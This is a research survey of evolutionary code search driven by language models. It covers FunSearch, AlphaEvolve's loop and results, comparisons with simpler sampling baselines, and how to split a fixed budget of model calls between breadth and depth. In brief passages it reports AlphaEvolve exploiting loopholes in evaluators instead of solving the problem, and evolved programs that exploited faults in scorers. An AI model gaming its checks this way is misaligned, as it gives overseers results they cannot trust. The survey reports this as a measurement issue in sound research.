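Optimizers based on the sign of the gradient existed long before Lion. Lion was new in using one average for the update and another for the memory of past gradients. According to Chen and colleagues, earlier automated searches could not have found this because they fixed how a program tracked past gradients. Two optimizers from those narrower searches, PowerSign and AddSign, did worse than AdamW in their tests, and so did versions of Lion with only one averaging constant. The idea of using signs may not have been hard to find once the search space was large enough. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate evolutionary search that also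 arrived at sign-based updates, although its optimizer kept parts of Adam, which AdamW is based on.

The search that found Lion could not have found Muon, even with a larger budget. Muon treats a layer's weights as a matrix and repeatedly multiplies matrices to compute each update, but Chen and colleagues' list of functions has no matrix multiplication. AutoML-Zero's list includes it, but a search in that space must build a model and compute its gradients before an optimizer has anything to improve. After a trillion programs, the search had got only as far as a small image classifier.

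## Evolutionary search with language models, from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The searches behind AutoML-Zero and Lion changed programs at random, so almost all their mutations were useless or harmful. Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write the mutations. Selection works much as before, but a mutation can now be any edit a programmer might think of, and the search can work on ordinary code.

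FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, established the approach. It evolved one short Python function at a time and typically drew millions of samples from a small language model. Its best-known result was a record solution to the cap set problem, in which the goal is to choose as many points as possible in a certain kind of grid without any three lying on a line. Only four of 140 runs found it. At that rate, 24 runs give an even chance of at least one success, and 80 runs give a 90% chance.

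AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines in any programming language. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report that it needs thousands of samples, compared with millions for FunSearch.

### One change through the loop

A user of AlphaEvolve supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that gives any version of the program one or more scores. The system then repeats the steps below, illustrated with an image classifier example from Novikov and colleagues.

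1. A database holds the programs tried so far, with their scores. Its design combines two older ideas. One keeps the best program of each of many different types, and the other splits the programs into "islands" that evolve mostly on their own. Both prevent one early success from taking over the search.
2. The system draws a parent from the database, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration. It has to balance improving the best programs against exploring different ones.
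3. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and the user's instructions, which can include equations or research papers. In the example, the parent classifies 86.2% of images correctly and an earlier program 79.6%.
4. A language model proposes a change, usually as a list of old lines and their replacements. In the example, it adds three blocks to a network that had three, and replaces the Adam optimizer with AdamW.
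5. The evaluator tests the new program in stages. Only programs that do well on small, easy tests go on to harder ones.
6. The system stores the program and its scores, and the program can become a parent in turn.

Testing in stages can save most of the computing time. Suppose a quick test takes one minute, a full test takes 100, and one program in ten passes the quick test. Testing 1,000 programs then takes 11,000 minutes instead of 100,000.

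AlphaEvolve runs many of these cycles at once, and each step waits only for the results it needs. Novikov and colleagues designed it to try as many ideas as possible within a budget, rather than to finish each one quickly. But they note that slow evaluations limit how many mutations can build on one another. A single evaluation can take around 100 hours of computing, so they spread it over many machines where they can.

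### What a language model's knowledge adds

Random edits usually break ordinary code. Even switching from Adam to AdamW requires putting the right name in the right place and adding a new setting. A language model has learned from many programs that use AdamW, so it can propose the whole change in one step. AutoML-Zero struggled with changes like this, where several instructions are useless until the last one is in place.

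The effect on the number of edits needed grows over a long search. AlphaEvolve's best-known program, described below, needed 15 mutations, each building on earlier ones. If one edit in 100 provides the next improvement, 15 improvements take about 1,500 edits, compared with about 1.5 million if only one edit in 100,000 does.

The fall from millions of samples to thousands is consistent with this explanation, but AlphaEvolve also differs from FunSearch in its prompts and in how much code it can change. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, running AlphaEvolve with two models on the same problem, an inequality about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. The weaker model needed about twice as many calls but cost 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token, so it beat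 the published record for less money, a few dollars in total.

On a harder problem, the weaker model never found the most elaborate solutions. But some runs that used only strong models did worse than runs that mixed in weaker ones. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that the weaker models add variety. That would fit best-of-k theory, in which a wider spread can outweigh a lower average.

A model's knowledge also limits what it generates. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve excelled when a solution needed the right combination of standard ideas. They think it is probably unsuited to problems that require a deep new insight.

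Each edit also takes seconds and costs far more than a random one, because it requires a call to a large model. For mathematical problems whose solutions are quick to score, AlphaEvolve therefore usually evolves programs that search for a solution. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 or 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far, and it may try millions of possibilities. A thousand such programs at 1,000 seconds each would use more than 11 days of computing. Counting only model calls would leave out this second search, which is much broader.

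Novikov and colleagues also tested what each part of AlphaEvolve contributes, running each version three times on matrix multiplication and a sphere-packing problem. On both tasks, results were worse when they left out the background information in the prompt, and when the system made independent edits to the same starting program instead of evolving new programs from earlier candidates. On matrix multiplication, results were also worse when they used only a small model, let the search change only one function, or stopped it from evolving its own instructions.

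### The 48-multiplication method

The textbook method for multiplying two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven. Two 4×4 matrices can be multiplied by splitting each into four 2×2 blocks, then using Strassen's method to combine the blocks and again to multiply each pair of blocks. This takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the textbook 64. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers.

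Novikov and colleagues describe this as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. A method with 47 multiplications already existed, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Other methods with fewer than 49 do not work when the entries are themselves matrices, which rules out applying them repeatedly to multiply larger matrices.

AlphaEvolve found the 48-multiplication method by evolving a program that searches for such methods, starting from a standard one that gradually adjusts numbers. The evaluator ran each version from several random starting points and recorded the fewest multiplications it reached and how often it reached that number. The evolved program added random noise to escape dead ends and a penalty that pushed the numbers toward multiples of one half, which makes an exact solution easier to obtain. Versions of this program improved the record for 14 sizes of matrix.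 The records for 3×3 and 5×5 matrices stayed at 23 and 93 multiplications.

Reducing the number of multiplications from 49 to 48 saves 2% each time the method is applied. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, it can be applied recursively six times, which saves about 12%. The number of additions also matters, and *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations.

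People soon improved on the result without another large search. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, used the symmetries of matrix multiplication to turn AlphaEvolve's method into one that still takes 48 multiplications but needs only rational numbers instead of complex ones. The new method works in any number system except those in which 1 + 1 = 0. They also mention an earlier announcement of a similar 48-multiplication result.

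Mathematicians measure methods for multiplying very large matrices by their exponent. An exponent of 3, as in the textbook method, means that doubling the number of rows and columns multiplies the work by eight. Strassen's method has an exponent of about 2.81, and the 48-multiplication method has one of about 2.79. Other theoretical methods have much lower exponents. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (2026) cites an August 2026 paper that used AlphaEvolve to improve the best known exponent. It also cites OpenAI's October 2026 proof that an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is possible. Neither result changes the number of multiplications for 4×4 matrices.

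### Gains in Google's systems

Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve job scheduling in its data centers. When a scheduler assigns jobs badly, a machine can run out of memory while its processors are still free, so those processors can't be used. AlphaEvolve evolved a short formula for ranking machines, scoring candidates with a simulator and records of past workloads. Novikov and colleagues then tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not used, and Google adopted it throughout its data centers. Measurements afterwards showed that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

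A second search sped up a kernel (a low-level program) that multiplies matrices when Google trains its Gemini models. The new version was 23% faster on average than one tuned by experts, and it cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup could have saved more than that. The search took days, whereas engineers usually spend several months on such a kernel.

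Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), published a year later, describes the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure. Engineers regularly use it to design the next generation of Google's AI chips. In two days, it found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory, work that had previously taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%.

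Other companies now use AlphaEvolve. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and FM Logistic found delivery routes 10.4% more efficient than its previous ones. The account lists only successes and omits the number of problems on which AlphaEvolve failed and the cost of the searches, so it can't show the returns to a larger budget. Most of these tasks also have an automatic score and a program that runs constantly, which makes even a small improvement valuable.

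### How results depend on the person who sets the problem

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in most cases and improved on it in several. Preparing a problem usually took a few hours at most. But the experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before AlphaEvolve reliably produced valid solutions.

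The clearest example of a human contribution is a problem about Nikodym sets. For every point in a finite grid with q points on each side, such a set must contain almost all of some line through that point, and the aim is to make the set as small as possible. When q is a square number, people already knew how to leave out about q^(3/2) of the q² points. Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only about q × log q. Ignoring constant factors, for q = 10,201 AlphaEvolve left out about 94,000 points, while the known method leaves out about 1.03 million.

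Georgiev and colleagues then reran the search, telling AlphaEvolve that the better result was possible but not how to get it. It immediately found constructions of the better type and eventually matched the known result. This one-sentence hint changed the outcome more than the whole first search had. In an open problem, however, nobody can be sure that such a hint is true.

Expert advice had a similar effect. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem, and that an insightful suggestion almost always improved the result significantly.

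The choice of score also mattered. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than the more obvious count of touching pairs, because the count doesn't reward moving two cylinders closer together until they touch. Some evaluators also had loopholes, which AlphaEvolve exploited instead of solving the problem.

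People sometimes improved AlphaEvolve's results. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a promising but complicated construction. The mathematicians simplified it by hand and added ideas from probability to get a better one, which beat the previous record.

### Parallel threads and total model calls

Georgiev and colleagues also measured the effect of running more of the search in parallel by running AlphaEvolve on the overlap inequality described above with 2, 5, 10 or 20 threads. Each thread made its own model calls, but all could build on the best solution found so far. They averaged the results over 100 runs with two threads and over fewer runs at the higher thread counts.

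AlphaEvolve beat the published record much sooner with 20 threads than with two, but it made more model calls in total, just as SkyPilot's parallel search used more GPU time. Georgiev and colleagues describe the data as noisy and do not give an exact ratio.

### A test against simpler searches

These results don't show how much a simpler search would have achieved with the same model, evaluator and budget. Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested this in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* by comparing two simpler methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system from Sakana AI designed to need few samples. They used ShinkaEvolve because AlphaEvolve is not publicly available in full.

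- **Independent sampling** asks the model for a complete program many times and keeps the best.
- **Sampling in rounds** asks for 20 programs, then shows the model three of those that ran successfully and asks for 20 more. After ten rounds it starts again. It picks the three programs at random and ignores their scores.

All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, with $20 of model calls for each of nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. They also used the same prompts, which contained little specialist knowledge. The table gives each method's best result, with AlphaEvolve's for reference.

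| Problem | Better if | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sampling in rounds | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
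| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn problem | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Packing 26 circles | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sampling in rounds did so on six, with two ties in each case. The simpler methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because more of their work could run in parallel.

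Some of the wins are weak evidence about research at the frontier. Independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve outright on only two problems, sums and differences of sets and the kissing number in 11 dimensions, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central one. All three $20 searches fell short of the earlier record on the first problem and far short on the second, where people had already found an arrangement of 592 spheres.

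### Changing the problem instead of the search

Gideoni and colleagues then changed the setup of one problem, the uncertainty inequality, and kept the search methods the same. The problem is to find a function with certain properties. In AlphaEvolve's version, the function is a weighted sum of four standard curves, and the search chooses the weights. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight curves and rescaled them to reduce rounding errors. With the same $20 budget, all three methods improved from 0.3521 to 0.3482.

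The record before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. Searching within the old formulation therefore gained 0.0002, and the new formulation gained 0.0039, about 20 times as much. A larger budget for the original search could not have produced this gain, because the better functions were outside its search space.

Restricting the search space had the opposite effect. When Gideoni and colleagues limited the circles in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1, all three methods ended at 2.514, well below their earlier results. The search space had a similar effect in architecture search, where random search often matched more elaborate methods.

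Prompts can also make one method look better than another. ShinkaEvolve's prompt normally includes expert advice on packing circles. It reached its best result in all three runs with that advice, but in only one of three with the minimal prompt. The same advice made both simpler methods perform slightly worse, perhaps because it was written to correct ShinkaEvolve's typical mistakes.

### Kaggle competitions and optimization contests

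Gideoni and colleagues also compared the simpler methods with AIDE on ten Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench. Every method had 24 hours and one GPU, and submitted the solution with the best validation score. Programs for these tasks rarely ran without errors at first, so the researchers let the simpler methods debug each program until it worked.

Sampling in rounds beat AIDE on six of the ten competitions, and each method won five medals. Independent sampling matched or beat AIDE on only two competitions and won three medals. Showing the model earlier programs therefore seems to have helped more here than on the mathematical problems, even though sampling in rounds ignored scores when choosing those programs.

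On ten programming contests that ask for good approximate solutions to hard optimization problems, each method could generate up to 50 programs per problem, and both simpler methods beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the ten. Gideoni and colleagues suggest that ShinkaEvolve's small edits may waste attempts when there are so few, or that its strictly sequential search may commit too early to a poor approach. They also tested the design of agent scaffolds, where noisy scores were the main difficulty.

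### How far the comparison goes

The results support the claim that simple methods are competitive, but not that they are better. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve only once on each mathematical problem, because running all the methods cost more than $70 per problem. Luck can matter a lot in a single run, since only one of three circle-packing runs with the minimal prompt reached the best result. The test also used few problems. If two methods were equally good and never tied, a given one would still win at least six of nine problems 25% of the time, and at least six of ten 38% of the time.

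Gideoni and colleagues probably treated ShinkaEvolve fairly, since Gideoni did part of the work as an intern at Sakana AI and one of ShinkaEvolve's creators helped with its runs. But other evolutionary systems may be better. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its own system beat both ShinkaEvolve and OpenEvolve, another open-source program, on six of nine problems with equal budgets. The design of the search may therefore matter more than Gideoni and colleagues suggest, although six wins out of nine is weak evidence here too.

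A $20 budget may also be too small to show evolution's strengths. Gideoni and colleagues reply that this amount is normal for such tests, since ShinkaEvolve's circle-packing run cost about $12. They also point to later work with budgets of hundreds of dollars per problem.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The most elaborate agent combined evolution with AlphaProof, a system trained to prove theorems. Because Lean only accepts or rejects a proof, evolution had no way to select among unfinished ones, so a cheaper language model ranked them by how promising they looked. The agent solved nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators.

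Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the same nine problems to a basic agent without evolution or AlphaProof. It ran several provers in parallel, with no sharing between them. The basic agent solved all nine problems, but at a higher cost on the harder ones. The comparison favors the elaborate agent because it covers only problems that agent had already solved. It also does not show that independent sampling is enough, because each prover in the basic agent kept revising its proof in response to Lean's error messages.

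Even the cost advantage may depend on how well the simple agent is built. The agent in *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) used one long loop of writing, checking and revising, with more efficient access to Lean. On five Erdős problems, it cost less and succeeded more often than the full evolutionary agent using the same language model. It also beat three attempts by the basic agent, at a lower average cost per success.

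Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) gave independent sampling a fairer test, with larger budgets, in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. They point out that an evolutionary prompt contains earlier programs, so each new candidate uses about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. Comparing equal numbers of candidates therefore gives evolution about six times the token budget. They compared three evolutionary systems with independent sampling on five tasks, using up to 48 million tokens in each comparison.

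When Oved and colleagues compared the methods with equal tokens and removed programs that exploited faults in the evaluators, evolution's advantage was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. In one of these 12, sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, evolution won by 23% to 28%. The Heilbronn problem asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three is as large as possible. Independent sampling had also done worst on a Heilbronn problem in the $20 test, where sampling in rounds matched AlphaEvolve. Oved and colleagues explain that this problem allows a long series of improvements, each building on the last.

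By the end, independent sampling gained little from additional samples. The last doubling improved the best score by 3.6% on one task, 1.4% on the Heilbronn problem and less than 0.5% on the other three. The evolutionary searches were still improving when the comparison stopped, so their advantage would probably have grown with a larger budget.

A search can build on earlier results without most of AlphaEvolve's components. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept only the best program so far and asked the model for many edits to it in each round. With small open models, this method set a record for packing 26 circles, by only about three parts in a billion, and slightly beat AlphaEvolve on Erdős's overlap problem. On sums and differences of sets, it reached 1.1095, the same figure as ShinkaEvolve and well below AlphaEvolve's 1.1584. Repeated edits to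 the original program did just as well on that problem, so building on the best result gained nothing there.

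## Dividing a fixed budget between breadth, depth and shared results

A search can split a budget of C model calls into T rounds of N candidates (C = T × N), ranging from fully independent attempts (T = 1) to a single chain (N = 1). Comparing two finished systems reveals little about the effect of this choice, because the systems also differ in their prompts, memory and how they pick parents. Several studies from 2026 hold these fixed and vary only how the budget is divided. Others fix the number of parallel agents and let them read one another's results.

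### Spending 512 model calls

Xing and colleagues tested budgets of 8 to 512 calls with five small open models, four sizes of Qwen3 and one Llama model. They used three geometry problems: packing 26 circles in a square, the Heilbronn problem with 11 points in a triangle, and placing 16 points in the plane so that the closest pair is as far apart as possible relative to the farthest pair. In each round, the search asks the model for N new versions of the best program so far. Xing and colleagues ran every split ten times and scaled the scores so that 1 equals the best published solution.

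Spending some of the budget on depth usually scored higher than a single round of independent attempts. With 128 calls and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best split gained 0.119 on circle packing and 0.102 on the distance problem. With 512 calls, the 14-billion-parameter model gained 0.115 on the distance problem, and the 8-billion-parameter model went from 0.339 to 0.672 on the Heilbronn problem. For Llama on circle packing, no deeper split beat the single round's score of 0.843.

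Picking the best of about ten splits after seeing the scores makes depth look better than it is. Xing and colleagues allowed for this by shuffling the scores among the splits many times and checking how often chance produced a gain as large. Chance is very unlikely to explain the two gains at 512 calls, but it could easily explain Llama's apparent gain of 0.170 on the distance problem.

They then fitted a formula to the results:

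log(1 − V) = β₀ + a log T + b log N + c log T log N.

V is the average final score, so 1 − V is the remaining gap to the best published solution. The logarithms are natural. β₀ sets the gap after a single call. The coefficients a and b give the effects of more rounds and of more candidates per round, and are negative because both changes shrink the gap. The coefficient c describes how the two interact. If c is negative, an extra round helps more when each round has more candidates.

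For circle packing with the 8-billion-parameter model, a is −0.602, b is −0.496 and c is indistinguishable from zero. Without the last term, doubling the number of rounds cuts the gap by 34%, and doubling the candidates per round cuts it by 29%. Depth is slightly better at every point, so a single chain is best under the formula, but trading one doubling for the other changes the gap by only about 7%.

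The distance problem behaves differently. With the same model, β₀ is −0.590, a is −0.208, b is −0.290 and c is −0.106. For 16 rounds of 32 candidates, log T is 2.77 and log N is 3.47, so

log(1 − V) = −0.590 − 0.208 × 2.77 − 0.290 × 3.47 − 0.106 × 2.77 × 3.47 = −3.19.

The gap is e^(−3.19), or 0.041, and V is 0.959. The table repeats the calculation for other ways of dividing 512 calls and includes measured averages where Xing and colleagues report them.

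| Rounds × candidates per round | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 512 | 0.909 | 0.944 |
| 16 × 32 | 0.959 | |
| 64 × 8 | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| 128 × 4 | 0.934 | 0.941 |
| 256 × 2 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| 512 × 1 | 0.849 | 0.820 |

The formula fits the middle of the range well but the ends less well, and it underestimates how well independent sampling did. The best measured split scored 0.960, only 0.016 above a single round of 512, and chance could explain that difference. A single chain scored much lower than either. On this problem, a team unsure of the right split would have lost far less by going too wide than by going too deep.

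Replacing log N with log C − log T turns the formula into a quadratic in log T, whose best point is

T = e^((a − b)/2c) × √C.

For the distance problem this is 0.68√C, or about 15 rounds for 512 calls. Xing and colleagues warn against concluding that the best depth always grows with the square root of the budget. The square root comes from the form of the equation, and the best depths they measured varied irregularly across budgets and models.

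### When a search settles on the wrong kind of solution

The programs written during the search show why breadth can matter so much. For circle packing, the models wrote two kinds of program. Some laid out rows of equal circles by fixed rules and never scored above about 0.89. Others passed the layout to a standard numerical optimizer and reached about 1.0. One chain first tried the optimizer in round 13 and scored 0.998 by round 24. Another adjusted rows for 437 rounds before trying the optimizer, which raised its score from 0.82 to 0.98 in one step.

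On the distance problem, a short program that puts five points on an inner circle and eleven on an outer one scores 0.960. Programs that ran an optimizer from a generic starting layout tended to get stuck on worse arrangements. Six of ten chains ended with such a program, at scores from 0.58 to 0.95. One of these chains accepted an optimizer program scoring 0.675 in round 8 and rejected the next 504 proposals.

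These chains keep only the best program, so a new approach has to beat a well-tuned old one on its first try. Testing more candidates in the early rounds gives the search more chances to start with the right approach. If 2% of first proposals use the right approach, a round of 32 candidates has a 48% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 2% for a single candidate. A round of 512 is almost certain to include one but uses up the calls needed to refine it.

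Running several chains side by side also avoids depending on one start. Xing and colleagues built BaSE, which runs ten chains and, after each call, assigns the next one by balancing chains that score well against chains that have had few calls. On the Heilbronn problem with the 8-billion model and 512 calls, its best version averaged 0.874, compared with 0.715 when calls were assigned to the ten chains at random and 0.678 for the best setting of the ordinary search. The standard error on the 0.874 average is 0.174, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain. With four candidates per round on the same problem, BaSE scored at most 0.524, below the ordinary search's 0.550.

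With a fixed budget, running more chains leaves fewer calls for each. In most of the tests, 5 to 20 chains worked best, and 50 sometimes left each chain with too few calls.

### More runs or longer runs

Breadth can also mean running a whole search several times, sharing no information between runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of breadth by running each of three evolutionary systems, OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve, 40 times on each of five tasks. Every run used GPT-5 mini and made 200 proposals. From the logs, they calculated the expected best score for any number of runs stopped after any number of proposals.

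With a budget of 800 proposals, a tenth of the total, the best split between number of runs and run length depended on both the system and the task. On PRISM, a task about scheduling requests to language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. On Cloudcast, a task about copying data between cloud providers at low cost, EvoX did best with six runs of 134 and OpenEvolve with five runs of 162.

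The contrast on PRISM is fairly small, at least for OpenEvolve. One full-length run averaged 26.240 and the best of all 40 scored 26.256, a difference of less than 0.1%, so doing only a few long runs would have lowered its score by almost nothing. EvoX didn't need a large budget there either. With all 8,000 proposals available, its best result used 1,920, in 32 runs of 60.

The number of runs can also change which system looks best. The Cloudcast scores below are in thousandths, and higher is better.

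| System | Average of one run | Best of 40 runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 | 1.59 |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 | 1.52 |
| EvoX | 1.19 | 1.82 |

EvoX ranks last on a single run but first on the best of 40. As best-of-k theory predicts, a high average matters most for a single run, while a long upper tail matters most for the best of 40. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led with one run and EvoX with 40, although by less than 1%. The right-hand column should be read with some caution, because each system had 40 runs in total and its best of 40 is therefore its luckiest run. A fault in the evaluator for a third task, transaction scheduling, inflated the top scores, so the rankings on that task are a poor guide to the quality of the schedulers.

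Published comparisons usually rest on one to three runs per system. Oved and colleagues report that rankings from small budgets were unreliable on every task they tested, and that adding runs stabilized the rankings more consistently than making each run longer. They cannot predict the best split between number and length of runs for a new task without first testing a grid of combinations.

### Starting wide, then refining

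Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, compared parallel and sequential search with equal numbers of tokens. For parallel search, they repeatedly prompted a model to improve the same starting solution. For sequential search, they showed the model its recent results and tested 12 versions, each pairing one of four prompts with one of three ways of choosing parents. The five tasks were Cloudcast, circle packing, finding a route through 100 cities, a scheduling problem for cheap but interruptible computers, and writing a prompt for grade-school mathematics problems.

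On every task, several sequential versions beat parallel sampling, but the winning versions differed from task to task, so picking a version at random would have been risky. Parallel sampling usually lost on the route problem and usually won on circle packing.

Sequential search also became repetitive. Sakarvadia and colleagues represented each solution's content as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were. New solutions grew more alike as a sequential run went on, while parallel samples stayed more varied. The repetition probably arises because the model keeps seeing its own earlier answers in the prompt.

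Forcing variety, for example by rejecting any solution too similar to those already in the pool, produced more varied solutions but not reliably better ones. On circle packing, the average best score fell from 2.44 to between 2.04 and 2.34, depending on the rule. Good runs also became repetitive, but around good solutions, and pushing them away from those solutions made results worse.

The quality of the first 15 solutions did predict success. Sakarvadia and colleagues therefore spent part of the token budget on parallel sampling, kept the 15 best results that were not near duplicates, and spent the rest on sequential search. Averaged over the 12 versions, this split beat both a fully parallel and a fully sequential search on all five tasks. They suggest sampling in batches and switching to sequential search once the best score levels off.

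They also added an opening parallel phase to three established systems, ShinkaEvolve, OpenEvolve and optimize_anything, each of which then started from the single best sample. Final scores rose by 2% to 21% on the same total budget. The rule for switching had settings specific to each task, and the gains were measured on the same tasks the researchers had used to study the rule, so a new task might benefit less. Still, the result agrees well with Xing and colleagues' chains, where a poor start could waste hundreds of rounds.

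### One hundred agents, alone or in teams

In all these searches, parallel attempts either share nothing or share results through a fixed rule for choosing parents. While they work, agents can also tell one another what they have learned. Wang and colleagues tested this on the 12 tasks described earlier, mainly with Qwen3.8-27B.

The comparison covered three ways to use 100 agents: all working alone, in ten separate teams of ten, or in a single team. Members of a team have their own workspaces and share a forum, where any of them can post results, code or warnings. Nobody assigns the work. In every case, an evaluator picks the best solution, so a team of ten counts as one attempt but uses as much of the budget as ten independent agents.

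The first 20 independent agents achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that about 100 achieved, and the first 50 achieved 81% to 100%. Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and by 27% on average across all 12. One team of ten beat the best of ten independent agents by 10% on average.

Much of the 27% average gain comes from one task, completing proofs in the language Lean, where the best of 100 independent agents scored 19.0 and the best of ten teams scored 54.8, a gain of 188%. The average gain over the other 11 tasks is about 12%. Teams scored 8% lower than independent agents on a GPU task where almost every agent failed, probably because the members had little of value to share.

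Much of the gain also depends on the model, because one that usually does well alone benefits less from teammates' results. When Wang and colleagues repeated eight of the tasks with the stronger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams of 100 agents still led on only three, and one of those leads had shrunk to 2%. On the Lean task, independent agents led by about one point.

Wang and colleagues tried a single team of 100 agents on four tasks, and ten teams of ten beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two of the tasks, the single team also did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Scores fell on all four tasks when the team grew from 64 to 100 members. Large teams tend to converge on one solution, as noted earlier, but the forum may also have contributed to the drop. It held thousands of posts by then, and its index listed only the newest 100 and those a member had not read. The evidence is limited,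 because each team of 100 was run only once or twice.

The best team size varied by task. On the task of classifying the nodes of a network, both teams of 50 reached the maximum score of 100, while the expected best score was 95.1 for ten teams of ten, 77.6 for twenty teams of five and 81.5 for 100 independent agents. On a GPU task, teams of ten reached 16.5, compared with 14.5 for teams of 50 and 13.9 for teams of five.

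Very small teams may gain little from sharing. On the node task, two agents that shared a forum for six hours averaged 57.4, compared with 57.6 for the better of two independent agents.

### What a team must gain to pay for itself

A team produces better work on average than a single agent, but grouping 100 agents into ten teams gives the evaluator only ten results to choose from instead of 100. Wang and colleagues compare these effects using the formula for the best of k normally distributed scores, roughly the mean plus σ√(2 ln k).

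Let one agent's scores have mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and let a team's have mean μ₂ and standard deviation σ₂. A budget of B agents pays for B independent attempts or, with s agents in each team, for B/s teams. Teams have the higher expected best score when

μ₂ + σ₂√(2 ln(B/s)) > μ₁ + σ₁√(2 ln B).

If both standard deviations equal σ, the team's mean has to be higher by at least

σ(√(2 ln B) − √(2 ln(B/s))).

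Multiplying and dividing by the sum of the two square roots gives

2σ ln s / (√(2 ln B) + √(2 ln(B/s))).

The denominator of this fraction grows with the budget and the numerator stays the same, so teams need a smaller advantage when the budget is larger. With exact values instead of the approximation, a team of ten needs a mean score 1.30σ above a single agent's when there are 20 agents in total, 0.97σ above with 100 and 0.73σ above with 1,000.

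On the node task, for example, single agents averaged 52.1. The normal curve put the expected best of 100 at 81.7, close to the measured 81.5. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the expected best of ten teams is 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5, or 92.1. The measured best was 95.1.

With a single team of 100, s = B, so ln(B/s) is zero and the expected score is the team's mean. Variation between such teams doesn't help, because the evaluator has only one to choose from. A single team can therefore beat smaller teams only if its mean is much higher.

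The formula also explains why teams keep improving for longer. The slope of its left side with respect to B is σ₂/(B√(2 ln(B/s))), which is larger when each attempt uses more of the budget, because the search has made fewer attempts and its curve is still steep. At 20 agents and with equal standard deviations, the slope for teams of ten should be about 2.1 times the slope for single agents. Averaged over the tasks, an extra agent added 1.27% to the teams' best score and 0.64% to the independent agents' best score, a ratio of 2.0.

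The predictions for individual tasks are much less reliable. The table compares the predicted and measured gains of ten teams over 100 independent agents on six of the 12 tasks.

| Task | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Node classification | +12.7% | +17.0% |
| Formal proofs in Lean | +222.7% | +187.7% |
| GPU code for an attention layer | +0.8% | +39.8% |
| Gravity measurements | −1.4% | +4.6% |
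| Advertisement placement | −28.0% | +0.7% |
| Stiff beam design | −17.5% | +1.7% |

The last three rows are the only ones of the 12 in which the prediction has the wrong sign. On the gravity task, the formula underestimated both groups, especially the teams. It predicted 31.1 for independent agents, who scored 33.1, and 30.6 for teams, who scored 34.6. On the other two tasks, it overestimated independent agents. For the beam, their mean of 7.81 and standard deviation of 2.58 imply a best score of 14.3 from 100 agents, but the measured value was 11.5. As in the earlier comparison with normal curves, a fit to the high scores alone would probably predict better.

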